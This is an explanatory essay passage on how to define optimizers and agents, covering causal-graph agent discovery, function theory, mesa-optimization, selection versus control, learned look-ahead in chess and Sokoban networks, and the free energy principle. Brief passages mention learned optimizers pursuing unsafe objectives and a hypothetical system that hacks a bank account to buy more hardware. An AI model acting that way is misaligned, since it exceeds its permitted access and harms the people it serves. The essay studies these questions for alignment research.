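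Kenton and colleagues then add a node for the mechanism behind each variable, meaning the rule by which its causes determine it. The mechanism behind the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice. The mechanism behind getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability

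0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

The best choice changes if somebody alters the ice or the placing of the cheese, but not if they alter both:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after heading right | Chance of cheese after heading left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
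| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The mouse must be able to find out about a change. If someone secretly moves the cheese for a single trial, the mouse goes the usual way, and we learn nothing about its goal. A change to a mechanism applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn about it and settle on a new policy.

If the policy responds as in the table, the graph gets an arrow from each of the other two mechanisms to the policy. The experimenter then cuts links to find out why the mouse responds. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If the ice instead sends the mouse either way with equal probability, the mouse's choice makes no difference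 to its position. It then stops responding to where the cheese usually is, which shows that it had been responding because of what its choices led to. Kenton and colleagues assume that a mouse with two equally good options always breaks the tie the same way, because switching for no reason would look like a response.

They call an arrow "terminal" if it remains when the first variable's effects are cut but disappears when the second variable's effects are cut. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy is terminal because getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph, but the arrow from the ice is not. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. So the choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither.

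Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under several assumptions, including that every agent always chooses the best policy available. When the assumptions fail, the graph can be wrong. For instance, the procedure treats a robot and a human as one agent if they share exactly the same utility.

### What the experiment adds

If the cheese has always been on the right, "get the cheese" and "be on the right" predict a mouse's behavior equally well. Moving the cheese to the left for a few hundred trials shows which goal predicts it better. MacDermott and Fox acknowledge that their score, which measures how well a goal predicts behavior under existing conditions, can fail to distinguish such goals, and they suggest that interventions might help.

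The condition also distinguishes goals from side effects. A person who thinks about a chess move for an hour warms their chair, but they would play the same moves if sitting cooled chairs instead, so they were not playing to warm the chair. The condition also works when there is a backup. A Go player with a stronger player standing by to take over would still choose different moves if they learned that their usual ones lose, so they are still playing to win.

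Whether the ball in the valley passes this test depends on which changes we allow. We can treat the direction it rolls as its choice and its height a moment later as the result. If we reshape the ground so that rolling left takes the ball up instead of down, it rolls right. If we level the ground, it doesn't roll at all. So the ball behaves like an agent that wants to be low. But reshaping the ground beneath the ball also changes the force on it. To change only the later results, we could install a lift at the bottom that carries every ball to a high ledge and leaves it there. The ball would still roll down, however often this happened, whereas someone who wanted to stay low would keep away from the lift.

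### The thing alone or with its maker

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat and the process that created it together are. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the replacement would have built a different thermostat. The paper treats programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards, in the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different program, but the finished program generally won't adapt, because its policy no longer changes. In their view, much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that made it.

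*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also excludes thermostats and objects that achieve outcomes by accident. Its example of something that does adapt is an advanced robotic gripper, which can adjust its policy when part of it becomes less responsive to commands.

The seven test cases divide differently depending on whether we include the maker, counting natural selection as one:

| Case | Changed result | The thing alone | With its maker |
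|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Its eddy sends leaves right instead of left | Stays where it is | Has no maker |
| Bottle cap | Sealing the bottle bursts it | Stays on | Designers would add a vent |
| Ball | A lift takes it from the bottom to a high ledge | Rolls down | Has no maker |
| Liver | Releasing sugar lowers blood sugar | Goes on releasing it | Selection would favor different livers |
| Thermostat | The "on" signal cools the room | Goes on sending it | Designers would reverse the switch |
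| Tree | Leaning toward light stunts its growth | Goes on leaning | Selection would favor trees that lean away |
| Chess program | Checkmating the opponent loses the game | Changes only if given the new rules | Programmers would give it the new rules |

By itself, only the chess program might pass, and whether it does depends on what counts as informing it. We can tell a person that checkmate now loses, but a programmer has to edit the rules in the chess program's code. A defender of the thermostat could then say that swapping two wires counts as informing the thermostat about its new heater. But swapping the wires gives the thermostat its entire new policy, while changing one rule leaves the chess program to find new moves in millions of positions that nobody has considered. That seems a good reason to count the program and not the thermostat, but it relies on how the program chooses moves,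 which the causal graph doesn't show.

### What a thing is there for

If we also consider what made them, then bottle caps and livers do depend on their consequences. The philosopher Larry Wright described this kind of dependence in *Functions* (1973). On his account, the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only pumping is a function.

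This gives the right answer for Filan's liver and the bank balance. Animals have livers because what livers do for the body helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Livers existed long before money, so nobody has a liver because livers make people richer. The stone has no function on this account, because a flood might have left it in the stream whether or not sand would collect behind it. A cap's function is to keep water in, but a new cap hasn't kept any in yet, so "because it does Z" has to refer to what similar caps have done or to what the designer expected.

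The philosopher Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 that Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. In one example, a scientist notices that a hose is leaking chlorine, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the release of gas results from the leak. By Wright's formula, releasing gas is therefore the leak's function, though nobody would say that the leak is for anything. Many later philosophers hold that having a function requires a history of selection, in which some variants spread because of what they did.

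Requiring a history of selection excludes the leak, but it seems the wrong requirement for an optimizer. If random errors on a disk produced an exact copy of Stockfish, the copy would win as often as the original, even though nothing had selected it for winning. Conversely, the cap has a function but does nothing that most people would call optimizing. Wright's account explains what it means for something to be "optimized", in Yudkowsky's sense, better than it explains what an optimizer is.

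### Downstream from an optimizer

A reader of Filan's post on bottle caps tried to make the definition account for an object's maker, since powerful optimizers with relevant goals made both of Filan's counterexamples. That is why the proposal mentioned earlier calls such things "downstream from an optimizer".

Filan agreed that the origin of caps and livers mattered. But his objection about Holiday Inns applies to natural selection as well as to the earth's crust. By the same test, natural selection would count as an optimizer of his income, and his liver would be downstream from it. The proposal has this problem because, although the relation's name mentions an optimizer, the test is still only a comparison with a world where the thing is missing.

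The reader then added that the system must come causally after the optimizer. This rules out the crust, which formed billions of years before the hotel chain, but it doesn't clearly rule out the liver. Someone who wants to earn more might stop drinking to avoid missing work, and the present state of their liver would then be an effect of their pursuit of income.

Another suggestion was to consider mediation. A liver affects its owner's bank balance only by affecting the owner's health, so it is better to call it a health optimizer. But it affects health only by changing the chemistry of the blood. If we always prefer the nearer effect, we get a list of everything the liver physically does, so this suggestion also needs the penalty for complexity described earlier. Filan thought "subgoal" was a computational notion, and hoped studying it might lead to a more computational definition of optimization.

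Neither mediation nor cutting links leads to the bank balance, but the two methods give different answers about what the liver is for. Cutting links shows that if healthy animals left no more offspring than sick ones, natural selection would stop favoring livers that keep animals healthy. For natural selection, health is therefore a means to something else, like the mouse's position on the ice, and the utility is the number of offspring, the last effect that natural selection responds to. Mediation instead identifies the effects nearest the liver, because it concerns the liver's own work rather than why livers exist.

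### Natural selection and its products

Natural selection responds to consequences slowly. Suppose a gene variant helps the liver to break down a plant toxin, and each copy of the variant leaves 1% more copies per generation than the alternative does. The ratio of the two then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. For the variant to go from 1% of the population to 99%, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes

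ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 924 generations.

At 25 years per generation, that is about 23,000 years. If the toxin disappeared and the variant became a 1% disadvantage, it would take about as long to become rare again. Meanwhile, animals would keep growing livers suited to a toxin that no longer existed. Natural selection responds only to what earlier variants did, whereas a designer who expects a change can plan for it before making anything.

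The direction of natural selection can also depend on which variants are already common. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each color is associated with a different way of competing for mates. Orange-throated males tend to do better against blue, blue against yellow, and yellow against orange, so each color becomes common in turn. No fixed ranking of the colors places each newly common color above the last, just as no utility function over drinks fits the circular preferences described earlier. But selection spreads a color only when males with that color leave more offspring in the population at that time. Natural selection can therefore respond to consequences without moving toward any particular kind of lizard.

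### Which changes, and how long to respond

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. They suggest measuring the speed of adaptation by making changes of different durations, and its effectiveness by comparing performance with and without the change. They relate Flint's terms to the same experiments. A system is more robust if it copes with more changes to its environment, and more retargetable if it responds to more changes in the goal.

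A claim that something meets the condition therefore needs a time limit. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat will be the same an hour later, but the manufacturer's next model may be different. In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, a forum post that introduces the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. The co-author hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. Humans would qualify, but an ant that fights for its queen probably would not.

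The result also depends on which variables count as mechanisms. MacDermott, who worked on both papers, later objected with Fox that *Discovering Agents* leaves this undefined. Their mouse example has the same causal structure whether or not the modeler labels some variables as mechanisms, but the procedure finds an agent only in the labeled version. This choice matters for a trained program whose policy is fixed. Suppose it always moves toward the cheese it sees. If the cheese starts appearing on the left, the program goes left. We could say it has adapted to a change in the world, or that it is following the same rule with a new input. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* concludes from cases like this that whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behavior we count.

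*Discovering Agents* has a partial answer, which the co-author wished they had emphasized more. In a game that repeats many times, mechanisms are the rules that govern every round, and the other variables are what happens in a single round. Roman Leventov, another commenter, objected that a policy need not stay fixed throughout a round, because people can change their policy after a single event.

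Leaving a variable out of the graph can also change which variable appears to be the decision. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But we could get the same result for a bottle cap by leaving out its designer, and anyone who took the label "decision" to describe the cap itself would again be counting the cap as an optimizer.

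The condition still excludes some things. Once people agree on the variables, the permitted changes and the time limit, they can agree on whether the behavior changed, and the stone doesn't count as an optimizer of leaves on the left under any time limit. Filan's worry about trained programs requires a short limit, because he wants to know what a program will do after training, when its makers are no longer adjusting it. A program that reads about a change in its surroundings and works out a new plan could pass within seconds, without any change to its code. But an experimenter would have to run the program to find out, and Filan wants to avoid running it.

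## Requiring search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Because this definition refers to a program's internal workings, someone might be able to recognize an optimizer without running it.

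Of the seven test cases, only the chess program meets this condition. The stone, the bottle cap, the ball, the liver and the thermostat fail because none of them generates alternatives and compares them. The thermostat has a stored target, but it goes straight from a temperature reading to "on" or "off". The tree also fails, since Hubinger and colleagues regard plants as following rules that natural selection has already produced.

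Under this definition, two things can behave identically although only one of them is an optimizer. The earlier thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees or below and off otherwise, in a room that gains or loses a degree per step. Suppose a second device predicts the temperature after each action and picks the action that leaves the room closer to 20, choosing "off" if there is a tie. At 19 degrees, it compares 20 with 18 and turns the heating on. At 20, the two actions are equally good, so it chooses "off". The two devices always do the same thing, but only the second is an optimizer, because it compares its options.

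Hubinger and colleagues used Filan's bottle cap, an example he credits to Demski, to explain why they look at internal structure. They say the cap's designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water, while the cap itself does no searching.

In an interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast, Hubinger gave another reason. Suppose we train a program on small mazes that each have a green arrow at the exit. A program that heads for the exit and one that heads for the arrow will do equally well. If we put the arrow in the middle of a larger maze, they will go to different places. The two programs behave the same in training, so to predict which one training will produce, we have to know what they look like inside, for instance how simple each one is.

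Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to suggest when training will produce a program that searches. Training can apply *P* bits of optimization to a program that will face *N* situations, each needing a different policy. Making the program able to do *x* bits of searching in each situation costs *f*(*x*) bits, and the situations share whatever is left. The total for each situation is

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

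For example, let *P* be 1,000 and *f*(*x*) be *x*². With ten situations, the best choice is *x* = 5, which gives 102.5 bits per situation, barely more than the 100 available without search. With fifty situations, the best choice is *x* = 25, which gives 32.5 bits instead of 20. Search is therefore more valuable when a program must handle more kinds of situation.

### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to this definition, which he thought covered only selection. A selection process can try a candidate, find out how good it is and discard it. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, builds and scores one candidate after another, and only the final choice matters. A control process takes a single path through the world, so a heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try again after it misses.

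A selection process is also easier to measure than a missile. Its candidates and their scores are given, so we can compare its choice with a random one. For a missile, we have to imagine the other paths it might have taken, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

Demski puts thermostats and plants on the control side. He describes a plant as a very complex thermostat with no target represented in any one place. The liver seems to belong with them, since it adjusts the blood's chemistry as conditions change. A bottle cap is barely a controller, because it has no meaningful sensors and no moving parts to act on its surroundings. The same is true of the stone and the ball. Natural selection belongs on the selection side.

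The chess program is both a selector and a controller. It selects each move by examining many and discarding nearly all of them, and it controls the game because it can't take back a move. We can judge it as a selector by whether it finds the moves that its own evaluation ranks highest, and as a controller by whether it wins. A program that wrongly valued knights above queens could be an excellent selector and still lose most of its games.

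Demski could not find an exact boundary between selection and control. One borderline case is a gambler facing several slot machines whose unknown odds never change. Every machine stays available, as in a selection process, but each bad pull costs money, so Demski counts the gambler as a controller. He also considered defining selection as optimization in which only the end result matters. That definition fits simulated annealing but not natural selection, which has no final output and requires every generation to survive. He ended by wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analyzing a thing rather than two kinds of thing.

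Demski's main objection to the 2019 definition is that it leaves out powerful controllers. A trained program that never searches might still push hard toward a bad outcome, although it wouldn't do so by planning to deceive anyone. Demski suspects that things start to resemble agents before they contain a search. He suggests that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one.

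### Solving a problem and changing the world

Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 definition, draws a related distinction in *two senses of optimizer*. The word can mean a system that solves a mathematical optimization problem or a system that pushes its environment in a certain direction. A linear program solver, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula within given limits, is an optimizer only in the first sense. If we connected its output to a robot's controls, we would have no reason to expect the robot to go anywhere in particular.

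Skalse's example of the opposite case is a simple reinforcement learning agent that stores what it has learned in a table. It learns to push its environment in a consistent direction, but Skalse says it runs no internal optimization algorithm. Whether that is true depends on what the table contains. If the table lists one action for each situation, the agent only looks up that action. If it lists a score for every action in each situation, the agent compares the scores and picks the highest, which seems like a very small search.

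One commenter objected that a solver running on a real computer rearranges the matter inside that computer, so every optimizer in the mathematical sense also optimizes its environment. Skalse answered that the solver is clearly different from a program that optimizes the state of the computer it runs on, and might be better at solving linear programs. Another commenter imagined a system that looks for the fastest way to answer a question and finds a program that hacks into a bank account to buy more hardware. Skalse replied that whether this could happen would depend on the system's design. The commenter agreed that the problem would go away if the system ranked programs by a fixed formula for estimating speed instead of by how soon the answer would actually arrive.

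The simple definition, Yudkowsky's score and Flint's optimizing systems all concern effects on the world, whereas the 2019 definition concerns solving a problem. A linear program solver whose answers nobody reads meets the 2019 definition, even though its only effect on the world is to warm the processor. Requiring search therefore excludes stones and bottle caps, but it also includes things that the idea of pushing the world toward a goal was never meant to cover. One of Skalse's co-authors avoids this by using "agent" for an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. The solver is not an agent in this sense, because it searches over numbers.

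### Optimizing without searching

Some things that seem to optimize don't search. The program described earlier that minimizes *x*² − 6*x* by solving 2*x* − 6 = 0 is given an explicit objective, but it never compares two values of *x*. Demski suggests that a guided missile may be similar, if it tracks its target with a simple model and calculates a course from formulas. It would then not be an optimizer by the 2019 definition, despite having a model and an explicit objective. It would be strange if we could make the missile an optimizer by replacing the formulas with a slower method that tried thousands of courses.

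The definition also excludes programs that perform well by following fixed rules. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A program that follows such rules plays as well as one that searches every possible continuation, but only the searching program counts as an optimizer. The researchers accept this because whoever found the rules did the optimizing beforehand. They expected many trained programs to be collections of finely tuned rules, since developers used far more computing power to train a program than to run it.

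An objective can be implicit, too. Suppose a program repeatedly replaces *y* with

*y*(1.5 − *xy*²/2).

If *x* is 4 and *y* starts at 0.6, the next three values are 0.468, 0.497 and 0.49997, which approach 0.5, or one over the square root of 4. But the program contains no statement of this aim and never calculates how far *y* is from it. Somebody who knows calculus could work out the aim from the formula, so we might relax the definition to include any objective we can find by studying the mechanism without running it.

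Hubinger and colleagues treat natural selection as an optimizer even though it has no written target, so the definition has to allow implicit objectives. But a bottle cap could then count as having an objective too, because someone who studies its shape can work out that it would keep water in. Only the requirement to search would then exclude the cap.

Hubinger and colleagues are also cautious about that requirement. Their concern is a system that pursues a consistent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a consistent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

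### The lookup table

Leaving out habits would matter less if every system that performed well enough had to plan. The agent structure problem is whether behaving like an agent implies being built like one. According to *Agent structure problem*, a page by Altair's research group, Garrabrant wrote a short post about the idea in 2019. The idea became better known after Wentworth (2022) described his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Wentworth also offered a bounty for progress.

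The standard counterexample is a lookup table that lists what a certain agent would do next after every possible sequence of observations. A machine that follows the table behaves exactly as the agent does but has no model and makes no plans. With ten possible observations at each step, a table that covers 20 steps needs about 1.1 × 10²⁰ rows. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, written during a fellowship run by Altair, points out that such a table keeps growing with the number of entries even when encoded as efficiently as possible. A program that calculates the answers doesn't have to grow.

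Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, builds on this difference in size. At each step, the environment sends the policy an observation and the policy returns an action. Altair imagines running every policy in every environment of some large class, then keeping only the policies that perform well and have a short description, a limit that excludes the lookup tables.

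Altair then supposes that we can measure how much agent structure each remaining policy has. He provisionally defines an agent as having a model of the world, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of its values for choosing among those results. He would like a formula for the least agent structure that a surviving policy can have, given its length, how long it ran, and how far it fell short of ideal performance. He hopes this minimum rises as the running time increases and the length and shortfall decrease. But the limit on length can't go below the length of an ideal agent, because a ten-line program can do only a limited amount.

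As Altair says, this isn't yet a theorem or even a conjecture, because most of the terms have no exact definition. He would be just as excited to see it disproved by a policy that performs robustly well without being built like an agent at all.

His own example of a maze shows why the choice of environments matters. In a maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit. Hubinger and colleagues had used mazes to argue that a training procedure that favors short programs might find a general method of searching for a path, because listing every turn in a long maze takes a long description. But the left-wall rule is probably shorter than any such method, and a program that follows it walks into dead ends and back out without comparing routes. A limit on length therefore helps exclude lookup tables but not simple rules like this one.

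### Looking for search in trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a trained program was an optimizer, because researchers understood little about the insides of neural networks and had no precise definition. Since then, several groups have looked for planning inside networks that play games.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The complete engine clearly meets the 2019 definition, because its programmers included a procedure that explores possible continuations and scores them. The paper tests only the neural network that suggests moves, without that procedure. The network has about 109 million parameters in 15 layers and chooses a move in a single pass through them, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is over 2600.

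Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network's choice of move depended on the move it would make next, after the opponent's reply. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move, and kept the 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not. The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. The researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and recorded the new values. They then copied the values for one square into the network while it was processing the original position.

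When they did this for the square where the later move would land, the log odds of the winning move fell by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the square they had changed and the square where the winning move would land, the most sensitive other square had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple probe to read the later move's square from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

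Searching requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested it with 609 puzzles. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the alternative, which suggests that it had been processing both. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though a probe rarely identified the seventh correctly.

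A searching system must also choose the option that scores highest, and this network sometimes doesn't. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, but the later layers tended to replace sacrifices with safer moves. Adjusting the network's internal values to counter this preference recovered the winning move in 71.7% of cases.

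The same network also estimates who will win from any position. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was better after the winning move than after the move the network chose. The network can therefore evaluate positions explicitly, but it doesn't always suggest the move that leads to the best evaluation. This is a problem for the claim that it picks moves by searching for a high score.

The other evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. They used probes to find plans in the network's internal values and to follow how the plans formed. When they altered a plan, the network's behavior changed. The plans emerged during training just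 as the network began to benefit from extra computing time. They thought the network's way of planning strongly resembled a search that runs forward and backward at once.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network plans its moves. The network stores future moves in particular groups of internal values. The connections between these groups encode how each action changes a position, so they amount to part of a model of the game. Plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. When a plan meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so a different plan can take its place.

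This matches the 2019 definition better than anything found in the chess network, because the Sokoban network builds possible plans and discards some of them. It is less clear whether the network has an explicit objective. Erasing blocked paths removes plans that can't work, but that differs from scoring each complete plan and keeping the best. The network might not meet a strict reading of the definition, but it would meet one that allowed implicit objectives.

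These studies suggest that researchers can look for search inside a network, though not yet in the way Filan wanted. Much of the evidence comes from running the chess network on thousands of positions. Jenner and colleagues chose chess partly because people know how to write chess engines by hand, and so know what kind of reasoning to look for. People lack that knowledge for most tasks that trained programs perform. Taufeeque and colleagues come closest to what Filan wanted, because they could read part of the planning method from the network's connections.

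Most people would probably call the chess network an optimizer even if these experiments had found only habits, since it would still beat them at chess. Filan, however, thinks agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He calls gradient ascent an optimization algorithm because he can tell that each step improves its objective a little.

Filan wrote in a later review of his bottle cap post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted. The 2019 definition doesn't count the bottle cap or the liver as an optimizer, but it also doesn't specify what would count as a search or an explicit objective among 109 million parameters.

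## Accepting degrees of optimization, and how far the describer decides

Another response to the triviality objection is to accept it. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's measure, one reader asked for a phenomenon that is not optimization, and another answered that this was like asking for something without a weight. On this view, everything optimizes, but some things do it better than others. A pebble barely optimizes anything. An animal can optimize for passing on its genes, though not very well. Humans are better at optimizing, but often pursue goals that conflict with each other.

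The word "optimizer" could still be useful if everything optimized to some degree. Everyone has a height, but "tall" excludes most people. Similarly, "optimizer" could mean something that scores far above a pebble, though this requires a scale that puts pebbles near the bottom.

### Whether anything scores zero

One objection to the graded view was that almost everything might score zero for optimization, just as some things have no mass. The view's defender replied that an exact zero is as unlikely as hitting the exact center of a target. Something that scores −0.0001 for one goal scores 0.0001 for the opposite goal, so it would have no degree of optimization only if it scored exactly zero for every goal. The next suggestion was a goal measured in whole numbers, such as winning electoral votes in a US presidential election. The defender answered that we should compare the expected number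 of votes with and without the thing in question, and that the two will almost never be equal.

Comparing optimization to weight is misleading because the ranking of optimizers changes with the measure, whereas two people with accurate scales agree about which of two rocks is heavier. Under Yudkowsky's score, a jammed switch that someone checks ten million times beats a chess program by almost ten million bits. If we instead count the alternatives that a thing compares before it acts, the switch and the pebble both score zero. So everything optimizes a little if we measure a thing's effects, but not if we measure certain ways of producing them.

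A reader of Filan's post on bottle caps suggested another scale, the range of circumstances in which a thing succeeds. The reader imagined a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. Humans could not expect to get it off, while an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer situations. A forum answer from 2026 similarly ranks AlphaGo as more of an optimizer than a language model that has had only its initial training, because AlphaGo plays to win at Go whatever the position, while the language model does radically different things when its prompt changes. This scale seems better than counting bits, but a boulder that stays put through every flood would also score well on it. To lower the boulder's score, we would have to count only circumstances that call for different behavior.

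Dovetail's researchers use two words instead of one scale. They call the ball in the valley an optimizer but not an agent, and they don't count the capped bottle as an optimizer. *Defining optimization* notes that most people are interested in optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and the ball is none of these. With two words, the researchers don't have to draw a line between the ball and the thermostat. But anyone who wanted "optimizer" to identify dangerous programs now needs a definition of "agent", and Altair's is provisional.

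### A theory in which everything makes inferences

The free energy principle is an example of a theory of purposeful behavior that applies to everything. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed it to explain the brain, and later extended it to living things and physical objects. According to *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience*, it explains why any physical thing appears to infer the properties of its environment.

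The argument starts from what makes something a separate thing. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, distinguish a thing's internal states, the external states, and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket. Once we know the blanket's history, we learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. *Answering Schrödinger's question* gives both the surface of a cell and a carefully chosen set of nodes on the World Wide Web as examples of such a boundary.

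The stone in the stream seems to have a blanket too. Suppose the water is warm on half the days and cold on the rest, and the stone's surface matches the water 90% of the time. The core takes its temperature from the surface, so the surface is the blanket. When the core is warm, the water is warm with probability 0.9, so an observer can interpret a warm core as a belief that the water is warm with that probability.

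Free energy measures how well such a belief fits. In bits, it is

*F* = *D*(*b*‖*r*) + log₂ (1/*P*(*s*)),

where *s* is the state of the blanket, *b* is the belief, and *r* is the correct distribution for the outside world given *s*. A warm surface has a probability of 0.5, so the second term is 1 bit. The stone's belief is correct, so the first term is zero and the total is 1 bit, the lowest possible for a warm surface. A belief in even odds would raise the total to 1.74 bits. A thing can reduce its free energy by improving its beliefs, or by acting to make its sensations less surprising.

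The stone does so well because the observer decided what its temperature means. The proof in the 2022 paper has the same structure. It defines the belief for each most likely internal path as the correct one, which makes the first term zero.

Pendulums seem to qualify in a similar way. In 1665 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam came to swing in time. The beam carries all the influence between them, so it can serve as the blanket. Anyone who knows where one pendulum is can work out where the other is, and can describe the first as having a belief about the second.

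The theory attributes goals as well as beliefs to a system. Friston and colleagues interpret a system's most likely paths as the ones it prefers, and more surprising sensations as less preferred. On this interpretation, a stone that usually lies still in cold water prefers to do so, much like Dennett's lectern. Friston and colleagues also mention a theorem that, for any behavior and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behavior optimal. For example, someone who hates getting wet but leaves their umbrella at home in every storm behaves optimally if they are certain each time that it won't rain.

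Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The Markov blankets of life* that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary agent, which optimizes the evidence for its own existence. By that standard, the stone is an agent if it has a blanket. Supporters of the free energy principle compare it to the principle of least action, from which physicists derive the motion of both stones and planets, and nobody objects that least action applies to everything. This comparison defends the free energy principle as physics, but we can't use a law that everything obeys to distinguish optimizers from other things.

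### Who draws the blanket?

Some critics doubt that the blanket is part of the thing. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced Markov blankets for diagrams of statistical dependence. The blanket of a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues argue that supporters of the free energy principle confuse this feature of a diagram with a physical boundary. They call the original tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary a "Friston blanket".

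They illustrate the difference with the knee-jerk reflex. A tap from a doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can also make those neurons fire. If the command is the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, because they are its effect. It also includes the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of that effect. So a boundary meant to separate the patient from the world includes the doctor's hammer. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because another person could move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then be in the blanket.

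The blanket also depends on how much detail the diagram includes. The hammer actually strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and each step added to the diagram changes what lies next to the neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues find similar choices in Friston's 2013 simulation, where particles formed a blob with something like a cell membrane around it. Friston picked the eight most densely connected nodes as the inside before finding the blanket. He also counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles exerted Newtonian forces on each other too. They argue that a claim about real boundaries needs further philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

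*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on their paper, also places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that the distinction is helpful but think it is too sharp. They propose a continuum between the two interpretations.

The mathematics is also in dispute. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) found that different works define the blanket in non-equivalent ways, gave counterexamples to the original central result, and concluded that the interpretation as inference was not sufficiently justified. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) replied that the critique concerned an early formulation, and discussed the difference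 between exact and approximate inference.

### Inert, active and strange things

The 2022 paper makes the theory more discriminating by sorting things into kinds. It divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside cannot directly affect, and active states, which the outside cannot directly affect. An inert thing has no active states, so nobody outside can observe whether it is making inferences. Friston and colleagues say this rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind, because claims about inference can apply only to active things.

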